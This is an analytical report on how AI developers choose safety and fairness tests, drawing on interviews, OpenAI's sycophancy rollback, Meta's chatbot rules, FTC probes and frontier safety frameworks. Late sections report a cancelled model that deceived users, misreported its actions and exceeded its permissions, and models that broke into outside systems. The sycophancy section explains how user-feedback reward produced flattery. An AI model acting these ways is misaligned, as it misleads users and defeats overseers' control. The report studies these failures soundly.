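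The team that chose groundedness had no plan for a bad result. When the employee asked whether the company would withdraw the product over poor scores, nobody answered. The team may have been protecting the product, but the reason could also be technical, since a low score isn't enough to tell whether the fault lies in the model, its instructions or the software that finds the documents. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning test results into improvements. One said that when testers report a problem late and have no solution, everyone decides to launch anyway and deal with it later.

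### Which groups get a test

In workshops held by Madaio and colleagues, each of the seven teams listed more groups of people than a single test could cover, so they had to choose. They considered how badly a failure might hurt each group, how easily they could get data or fix the problem, how much bad publicity a failure would bring, and which customers and markets mattered most to the company. The teams argued about which groups to put first more than anything else in the workshops.

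These considerations can favor different groups. One member of a text-prediction team said the team had been able to improve its product for British English quickly. That is a good reason to do it soon, but speakers of British English are unlikely to be the people the product serves worst. A colleague ranked speakers of African-American English above speakers of British English for both the harm they might suffer and the publicity risk to the company. In that case, concern about publicity favored the group that probably needed the test more, but it helps less when people don't use social media or nobody shares their complaints.

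People on almost every team also said that their company sorted markets into tiers and launched in the most important ones first. A manager on the text-prediction team said that the language tiers mostly reflected business opportunity. Madaio and colleagues worry that fairness tests will follow the same order, so that people in the lowest tier get both the product and the test last. Participants also said that launches did not seem to depend on fairness tests at all, so those people could get the product on schedule and the test much later or never.

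Several teams said their managers wanted evidence that the product treated some groups worse before paying for a test, but the teams needed the test to get that evidence. A criterion can go untested for years this way, even if no one has decided that it is unimportant.

Teams without money for a proper test often rely on their own judgment. Twelve of the 19 people interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues began with informal "vibe checks", trying out the product to see how it felt. These checks are cheap and often useful, but staff are bad at noticing problems that affect people unlike themselves. One team tested its training chatbot with a varied group of users, and a young Black woman found it patronizing. Nobody on the team had noticed this, and they agreed they had to address it. No customer had asked for this criterion and no law required it, so the team found it only because it had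 included her in the test.

### Fairness within a business limit

*Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, describes in detail how companies trade fairness against other goals. It includes interviews with 21 experts on fairness or recommender systems, 11 from industry and 10 from universities. According to *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Burke and Fiesler, 2025), these experts said they were constrained by competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win support from managers. They responded by "satisficing", or settling for a result that is good enough.

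Three of the industry experts said they make the system as fair as they can without letting a business metric fall by more than an agreed amount, rather than setting a minimum score for fairness. The example below uses invented numbers to show how that might work for a social network that recommends posts. The gap is the difference between two groups of creators in the share of their posts that reach a wide audience.

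| Version | Fall in user engagement | Gap between creators |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20 points |
| B | 0.2% | 16 points |
| C | 0.4% | 13 points |
| D | 0.9% | 3 points |

If the company allows engagement to fall by at most 0.5%, the fairness team chooses version C and can truthfully report that it released the fairest version that met the business requirement. If the company instead required a gap of no more than 5 points and then maximized engagement, it would choose version D. The tests and results are the same in both cases, so an outsider who sees only that the company measures fairness can't tell which rule it uses.

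When the business metric has a threshold and the fairness metric doesn't, no fairness result can block a release. OpenAI made a similar choice when, partly because of speed, it launched DALL·E 3 with a setting that scored lower on bias.

Smith defends this kind of compromise as a way to make gradual progress. Version C is better than version A, and a team that insisted on version D might lose its influence or its budget. One expert pointed out that if the company earns nothing, it will close and nobody will do any fairness work. This is a reasonable argument for limiting the business cost, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 0.5% rather than 1%, a choice that matters more in this example than anything the fairness team does.

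### Which arguments win funding

Deng and colleagues identify four things that might persuade a company to do more responsible-AI work. One is making the work easier, for example with tools that fit into what engineers already do. The others are long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers and users, and the need to comply with present or future laws. Practitioners chose these arguments with their managers in mind, so they may privately care much more about preventing harm than the list suggests.

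Reuel and colleagues conducted ten interviews with developers, in addition to counting what developers publish about social impacts. The developers said they run an evaluation if it supports adoption of the model, affects a business metric or is required. They said toxicity gets attention because it threatens the company's reputation. This fits the count of release documents, where offensive content was the most common of the seven subjects.

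The developers also described playing down bias in the current political climate. That would help explain why bias reporting declined until the middle of 2025, though not why it then rose. A company that avoids the subject so as not to anger politicians is protecting its business, but its customers don't necessarily lack interest in the test. The developers' account also weakens the idea that bias tests are missing because nobody knows how to run them.

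Commercial demand can add criteria as well as remove them. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explainability, which helps people understand why a system gave a particular answer, won support after customers showed they wanted it. One of Smith's interviewees called serving some groups badly "a market vulnerability", since those users could leave for a competitor. Another said online marketplaces benefit from recommending a wider variety of items, which can also give less popular sellers a better chance.

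These examples mostly concern people who use or buy the product, not outsiders such as data workers. Some researchers in the review warn that companies adopt ethical practices selectively, when it suits their business, and that justifying these practices by profit tends to produce superficial changes.

### What the legal department adds and prevents

To compare how well a product works for different groups, a tester needs to know who belongs to each group. Companies often don't collect this information or don't let testers use it. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues described this problem in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). In the study by Madaio and colleagues, a manager working on software that identifies skills in résumés knew of no approved way to collect the data, because the company's privacy rules protected personal information. Because of its contracts with customers,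 the team would also have had to make large changes to its software or data-sharing policies to get the data.

Two of the experts in Smith's 2025 study still lacked the demographic data they needed. Deng and colleagues found that companies have trouble recruiting testers from marginalized groups, partly because of limits on collecting such data.

Teams have found ways around this, but each has a drawback. Several considered asking their own employees to volunteer demographic details, although one participant objected that this would only cover people who "type like us, talk like us". One expert told Smith about using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that needs no demographic data. It is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 if one person out of many gets everything.

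Suppose a music service recommends four musicians 10, 10, 40 and 40 times. The Gini coefficient is 0.3 whether the two musicians with 10 recommendations are both women and the other two are men, or each pair contains one woman and one man. The metric measures how unequally the service treats musicians, but not whether women do worse. A team that switches to it because of privacy rules is now testing a different criterion, even if it still calls the result "fairness".

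Privacy rules protect people, so it would be unfair to blame every gap they cause on commercial priorities. But the rules often prohibit only the cheapest method, using data the company already has. One participant in the 2022 workshops suggested paying people to join a focus group or provide a dataset. If the company could lawfully do that but decided against it because of the price, cost is part of the explanation too.

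The law also raises the priority of some criteria. In four surveys reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners ranked several aims of responsible AI, and privacy came first in all four. The reviewers link this to existing privacy laws. Fairness and transparency ranked high in two of the surveys and lower in the other two. Privacy law may therefore have made companies more likely to test for data leaks and less able to test for discrimination.

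Practitioners often use the law to argue for a budget. They tell managers that a test is necessary for selling in a regulated market, which works especially well in companies with strong legal and compliance departments. A company may even hire staff and write policies because of a law that isn't yet in force. But early studies of finance, healthcare and personnel software found companies that officially required fairness tests yet rarely gave anyone the time or training to run them.

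Economic theory suggests that lawyers may also discourage tests because a court could later demand the results. The interviews offer little support for this. Deng and colleagues discuss many obstacles to responsible-AI work, but fear of creating evidence isn't among them. The nearest example in Smith's interviews concerns publicity. One expert said that asking users for opinions on unreleased features was too risky for the company's image, even if users signed confidentiality agreements.

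This is only weak evidence that the fear is rare. Someone who dropped a test on a lawyer's advice would have good reason not to tell a researcher. Some practitioners Yan and colleagues approached were so worried about revealing company secrets that the researchers offered to take notes instead of recording them. The lawyers who might have given such advice rarely take part in these studies.

### How far to trust the interviews

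Small samples can show that something happens and how. The fraud-detection dispute comes from a single team, but it shows the steps by which a customer's preference became the metric. It can't show whether this happens in 5% or 50% of projects. The larger review can't either, because its interview studies had an average of 27 participants, and combining many small groups of volunteers doesn't produce a representative sample.

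Recruitment could bias the results in either direction. Madaio and colleagues advertised partly on message boards about AI fairness, and van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences. People who care about testing are more likely to answer, and they may be more frustrated than their colleagues when a manager refuses a request. But teams with no interest in testing are probably missing, which would make the industry look more careful than it is. Three of the ten teams in the 2022 study declined to join the workshops.

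Interview findings also depend on who is interviewed. Deng and colleagues note that researchers mostly talk to engineers, responsible-AI specialists and designers, and much less to product managers, lawyers, executives or purchasing staff. A tester may remember that a manager rejected a test to save money, while the manager remembers rejecting it because it was unreliable. The 2022 study is a partial exception because 12 of its 33 participants were program or product managers, though they had all agreed to join a study about fairness.

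The studies are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research helped write both the 2022 study and the 2026 review, and Michael Madaio, who led the 2022 study, worked with Smith on the interviews with the 21 experts. Researchers who share colleagues and contacts may ask similar questions of similar people, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

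Observed behavior would be better evidence than interviews and surveys, and the 2022 study contains a little of it. After the first workshop, Madaio and colleagues encouraged each team to keep planning its fairness test. By the second workshop, two to six weeks later, none of the seven teams had met about it, although some had other fairness work under way. The participants had volunteered and had said the subject mattered to them. The researchers didn't establish whether the reason was product deadlines, lack of interest or the expectation of a second workshop.

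Only two of the 161 studies in the review included a controlled experiment. A researcher could show several hundred product managers the same proposal for a dependence test and tell half of them that a large customer had asked for it. If that half approved the test far more often, that would be direct evidence that customer demand affects the choice of criteria. The researcher could vary the cost, delay and legal risk in the same way to find out which matters most.

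Most of the reviewed studies also concern older systems that make predictions, such as credit scores. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A bank that buys a fraud detector can often tell its supplier which errors it cares about. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has millions of customers who want different things, so its staff may have much more freedom to decide what to test.

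## Incident reviews, leaked documents and court records

Incidents sometimes produce better evidence than interviews, because a company may explain its mistake publicly, an employee may leak a document, or a court may release one. The clearest records concern chatbots from OpenAI and Meta. Some staff at both companies had doubts before the public knew of a problem.

### OpenAI's flattering update

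On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions, behavior that AI researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

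OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought it rather thin. Willison was much more impressed by OpenAI's May 2 review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good engineering report on an outage. The review describes how the company trained and tested the update and why it went ahead with the release.

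During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the model towards answers with high scores. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

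An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose the model can respond to a bad business plan honestly or flatteringly. The honest answer scores 0.8 on OpenAI's other measures and 0.5 with users, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of w and everything else a weight of 1 − w, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The flattering answer scores higher when w is above about 0.43.

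OpenAI then checked the update in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of quality | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked it |
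| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the company's researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had no metric for sycophancy and no threshold that could block a launch.

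OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had liked the new version. It later called this the wrong decision. The review doesn't identify who made the decision or mention whether anyone brought up a deadline or a competitor.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published tests for sycophancy in 2023 and found that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The lack of a valid test is therefore not a good explanation for this gap. A better excuse is that OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and so thought the risk was small. But it clearly gave more weight to the result of the user trial than to the testers' doubts. User approval is a commercial measure, although it is also a sensible way to judge whether a product is good.

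A trial like this is likely to miss harms that affect few people. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be about 15 people, too few to move the average rating much. They might also be among the users most likely to press thumbs-up.

The flattering version was in general use for only a few days, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people it harmed. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress.

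### From the rollback to new standard tests

In October 2025, six months after the update, OpenAI published its benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health and added both subjects to its standard tests for future models.

In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Adam died two weeks before the flattering update, so it can't have caused his death, but the complaint also concerns how OpenAI tested the original GPT-4o. His parents allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch in May 2024, a day before Google presented its own new models. The Washington Post had already reported in July 2024 that employees described a rushed week of testing. OpenAI denied cutting corners at the time,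 though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. It also denies responsibility for Adam's death.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations among the areas it was working to improve. That month, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would use their powers to protect children, according to eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered several companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions.

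The lawsuit and the regulators may have sped up the introduction of new tests that some staff already wanted. OpenAI had mentioned its research on emotional reliance in May, before the legal pressure began, and described it as work that had not yet reached the release process. It also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on emotional reliance at about the time GPT-5 came out in August.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for three subjects. In the table, "bad answers" are those that don't fully comply with OpenAI's written guidelines or, in the clinicians' column, those that clinicians considered undesirable. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

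| Subject | Weekly users who show signs | Fall in bad answers, real use | Fall in bad answers, clinicians | Automated test score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people. OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so its estimates could change considerably.

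The August model had its highest score on suicide and self-harm, the one subject that OpenAI was already testing as standard. The same pattern appears in the longer list of scores in OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, where the model scored at least 0.65 on established categories such as threats and extremism, but 0.51 on emotional reliance and 0.27 on mental health. This is what one would expect if staff put their effort into whatever the company measures. However, OpenAI deliberately filled the new tests with conversations that were likely to go wrong, so some of the gap could come from harder questions.

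The automated test also showed a larger improvement than clinicians found. On emotional reliance, the share of bad answers fell from 50% to 3% in the automated test, a drop of 94%, while clinicians found a drop of 42%. The two comparisons used different starting models, but this doesn't obviously explain the gap, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. One likely reason is that OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so the test measured what the model had been trained to do. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. A score of 97% therefore means that the model closely follows OpenAI's idea of a good answer, on which experts partly disagree.

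User preference still plays a part in these decisions. In later work, OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of safety concerns from earlier conversations to help it recognize danger. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also reasonably checked whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference either way. User approval had outweighed a safety concern in April 2025, but the two didn't conflict here, so the result can't show which OpenAI would now put first.

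### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. According to Reuters, the rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false medical information, and false stories about public figures if the chatbot added that the story was untrue.

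Meta had set a limit to protect children, but it was very permissive. Like OpenAI's safe completion rate, any score based on Meta's rules would depend on what the rules forbid, so a sensual reply to a 14-year-old would count as a pass.

Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. This is some evidence against the idea that lawyers and policy staff restrain product teams. The approvers may have passed hundreds of examples without reading each one closely, or may have thought the rules only needed to exclude what was clearly illegal, and we can't tell which from their approval alone.

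Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed romantic conversations with children, and a spokesman said they were errors and inconsistent with its policies. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters asked about. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them.

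Reuters also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments. One of Meta's chatbots told him it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries. He probably would not have made the journey without the invitation. Meta's rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet.

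There is some direct evidence of commercial pressure. People familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers for introducing AI companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the companions boring.

In January 2026, internal Meta messages about AI companions became public through a child safety lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general had brought against the company. Reuters reported that in early 2024, safety staff had objected to companions designed for romantic roleplay involving minors. According to meeting notes, Zuckerberg wanted weaker restrictions than staff had proposed and more emphasis on users' freedom to choose. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading impression. A few days before the documents became public, Meta had announced that it would suspend teenagers'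 access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

These notes come closer than OpenAI's review to showing a commercial motive, because they connect a named executive with the rejection of a specific safeguard. But they record employees' understanding of what Zuckerberg wanted, and the stated reason is choice, not revenue. Either a desire for a popular product or a dislike of censorship could lead an executive to give the same instruction. The documents also concern which behavior to allow, so they are only indirect evidence of which tests Meta ran.

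### Tests under legal privilege

In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get legal advice. A separate rule protects many documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If an engineer discovers that a chatbot leaks account data, people suing the company can question the engineer under oath about the leak, even if they can't see a memo about it to the legal department.

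Meta's lawyers have recommended using privilege this way, though for a different product. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former employees had given Congress about research on children in virtual reality. According to the documents, Meta's legal staff had suggested that researchers could reduce the risk of sensitive studies by describing findings more vaguely and by involving lawyers so that privilege would apply. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022.

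Such advice might lead a company to run more tests. In the earlier example of a company deciding what a test is worth, the legal record it would leave was one reason not to run it, and privilege weakens that reason. But privilege also gives the company a reason not to publish, since disclosing a protected document to outsiders can end the protection. The company may therefore learn more about its product while the public learns less. Vague wording is worse, because a product manager who reads "some users may have a suboptimal experience" may not realize that children are in danger.

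Courts don't accept every claim of privilege. After a theft of customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate. The bank refused to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, because it would have commissioned a very similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. Safety tests that a developer runs before every launch also look like ordinary business, so involving a lawyer may not be enough to keep them secret. Privilege seems more likely to cover a special investigation after something has gone wrong.

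### The FTC asks for tests and advertisements

The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it looks at what AI developers tell the public as well as what their products do. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to companies including Meta, OpenAI and xAI (Fortune, 2025). It asked about safety tests and about how the companies used advertising and other statements to inform users and parents about possible harms. In an earlier demand to OpenAI, the FTC had asked for the company's advertisements, its statements about the limits and risks of its products, and any research on how well consumers understood them, according to the law firm FKKS.

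A broader investigation began in the summer of 2026, after several incidents in which AI models broke into other organizations' computer systems. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the agency wants marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) but declined to comment further. The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law. Also on October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

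Investigators who ask for test results and advertisements together can compare what a company knew with what it claimed. This could encourage developers to test more, because under US law companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A developer that advertises its chatbot as safe for people in distress, for example, needs evidence for this. But developers could also respond by claiming less. A developer that removes the word "safe" from its website and never tests how its chatbot treats distressed users has made no false statement about them.

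The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which don't require a false statement. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. Emotional dependence could meet this definition, especially in children, so a company that says nothing could still be liable. But because the definition concerns harm to consumers, it would be hard to use on behalf of a data worker who bought nothing from the company but screened violent images for it.

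The FTC's investigation may also obtain test results that a developer doesn't control. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), relaying a CBS report, notes that the FTC plans to request information from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A developer will have more trouble keeping its results secret if it has shared them with an outside tester, so cautious lawyers might advise it to share fewer.

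### A release that OpenAI canceled

Safety criteria sometimes outweigh commercial priorities. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

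Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement at working without human help. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, the model did worse than before on two key tests. It didn't always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without permission and tried to use outside tools. A model that works for longer without supervision has more opportunities to misreport its actions and exceed its permissions, so the safety problem was closely tied to the main selling point.

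This decision also shows how much OpenAI's process had changed. Sixteen months after promising that deception could block launches, the company blocked one partly because of deception. Its card for GPT-6 Astra, from early September, already had a section on deceiving users, with one test on coding and another with a broken search tool, so the criterion was not a pretext invented for this decision.

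The cancellation hurt OpenAI commercially, but only to a limited extent. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, at the same price as its predecessor and with a claimed speed increase of at least 30%. But OpenAI's customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks past the planned October launch for a new flagship model.

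OpenAI also had business reasons to be careful. Its models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems and gained unauthorized access to an Australian government system, and the FTC was already investigating. Another embarrassing incident could have cost far more than a few weeks of sales. Business customers would also have objected to an agent that ignored its instructions and then lied about it. The case shows that a launch date doesn't always take priority. But because safety and commercial interests favored the same decision, it doesn't show that OpenAI would give up as much to protect people who aren't its customers.

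An older case is better evidence on that point. In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and held back a wide release because of the risk of misuse. The victims would mostly be people who weren't OpenAI's customers, such as the person whose voice was copied or a grandparent tricked into sending money to a fraudster. Other companies were already selling voice cloning, so OpenAI was giving up sales in an existing market. Fear of a scandal in an American election year may also have contributed to the decision.

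OpenAI has since made its precautions more formal. On the day it confirmed it was canceling GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described precautions for three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Training takes place without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

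These precautions cost money as well as time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20%, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of safety monitoring directly on to customers. A developer would not accept these costs for short-term profit alone, but it might if it were worried about lawsuits, regulation and its reputation.

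### Selection, self-description and cause

Cases like these become public because something went wrong, someone sued or a company wanted to announce that it had been careful. Suppose a developer's testers have doubts about 20 small updates in a year. The developer holds back five and launches the other 15, one of which causes a scandal. Outsiders hear about that launch, but not about the 14 that went well or the five updates that the testers stopped. They can learn from the scandal that a user trial can outweigh testers' doubts, but not how often it does or how often the testers are right.

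The people who wrote or released these records also have interests. OpenAI reviewed its own update and presents the launch as an honest misreading of the evidence. That may well be true, but a review that described pressure to keep people using ChatGPT would have helped anyone suing the company. The people who leaked Meta's documents and the state that sued Meta had an incentive to choose the most damaging pages. Documents that a court or regulator demands are better evidence, as long as they include the company's side of the discussion as well as the extracts that one party quotes.

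Even a complete record may not show why a company made a decision. OpenAI launched the flattering update after seeing that users liked it, but it might have done so anyway because the testers' concern was vague and unquantified. Distinguishing these explanations would require a similar update that made testers uneasy in the same way but that users disliked. If OpenAI had held that update back, user approval probably decided the first case. If it had launched both, the main problem was that testers' impressions carried too little weight, regardless of what users thought. Similarly, Zuckerberg reportedly wanted fewer restrictions, but Meta's staff might have adopted permissive rules without being told to.

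## Risk lists in company safety frameworks and in law

OpenAI had no threshold for flattery that could have stopped its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It did have thresholds for a few other risks in its safety framework, a published policy that lists the severe risks a developer tests its models for and sets out what the developer will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Nine days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of risks. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks, and a European code also asks for them, so legislators now help decide which risks are listed.

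### What three companies track

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) with their earlier versions. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Company and version | Risks with thresholds | Main changes |
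|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Removed persuasion. Moved nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication and long-range autonomy to a list for further research |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones that could do as much damage as COVID-19; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Added automated AI research and downgraded self-replication in 2024. Gave misalignment its own threshold in 2026. The thresholds no longer name nuclear or radiological weapons |
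| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Added deceptive AI in February 2025 and manipulation in September 2025. Autonomy, on the 2024 list, is no longer a separate entry |

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to harm, and the ability that would cause the harm must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

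OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these conditions. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI had already tested for persuasion, so the lack of a test does not explain the decision. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o borderline medium on persuasion and low on its other three risks. It had also promised not to release a model that posed more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025), so persuasion was the category in which GPT-4o had come closest to the limit. This would have given OpenAI a commercial reason to drop the category, but the stated reason is also plausible, because propaganda is much older than AI and usually works slowly.

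The old tests would probably not have caught the flattering update. They mostly measured whether a model could persuade people, but the problem was that the update made the model agree with them.

The condition that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy excludes some risks that could kill many people. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users worsens depression, and one user in 100,000 dies as a result each year. Those 10,000 deaths a year would be severe by OpenAI's definition. But they would happen one at a time, and OpenAI could change the chatbot once it noticed the problem, so the risk would probably not meet the condition. There is a good argument for testing for sudden disasters first, since nobody can correct them afterwards. OpenAI does test for emotional reliance, but outside this framework and without a published threshold.

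OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list, even though they would rank near the top of any list based on severity. It explains that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it can't study the risk fully without the government. Like the law against generating sexual images of children, this is a convincing reason that has little to do with sales.

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The two companies made opposite decisions about much the same risk, though both could read the same research. A representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests, including studies with human participants (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). Google DeepMind (2025) described its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. It still calls its manipulation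 threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that crosses it, because the harm would be slow, society could defend itself, and stronger security would have "substantial costs to innovation."

### Clauses about less careful rivals

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AiNews linked this provision to growing competition. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

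Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning in its ordinary risk assessments. If other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, the company counts the extra risk from releasing its own model as low. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and 90 of them can already get it from a rival's unprotected model. A second unprotected model would help at most ten more. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but once both models are available, each company can argue that restoring its own safeguards would achieve little.

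Anthropic's revision of February 2026 went further, dropping the commitment in earlier versions of its policy to pause development or release if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem: if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

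Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's models have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's have a 2% chance. If the careful developer pauses, the rival's 2% risk remains. Continuing is safer overall only if the careful developer's safety research and other work reduce the rival's risk to below 1.5%. Nobody can measure these figures well, and a company that would lose sales by pausing has a commercial reason to believe that continuing is safer.

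Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It does not promise this in a close race against a careless rival, but says it would strongly consider pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

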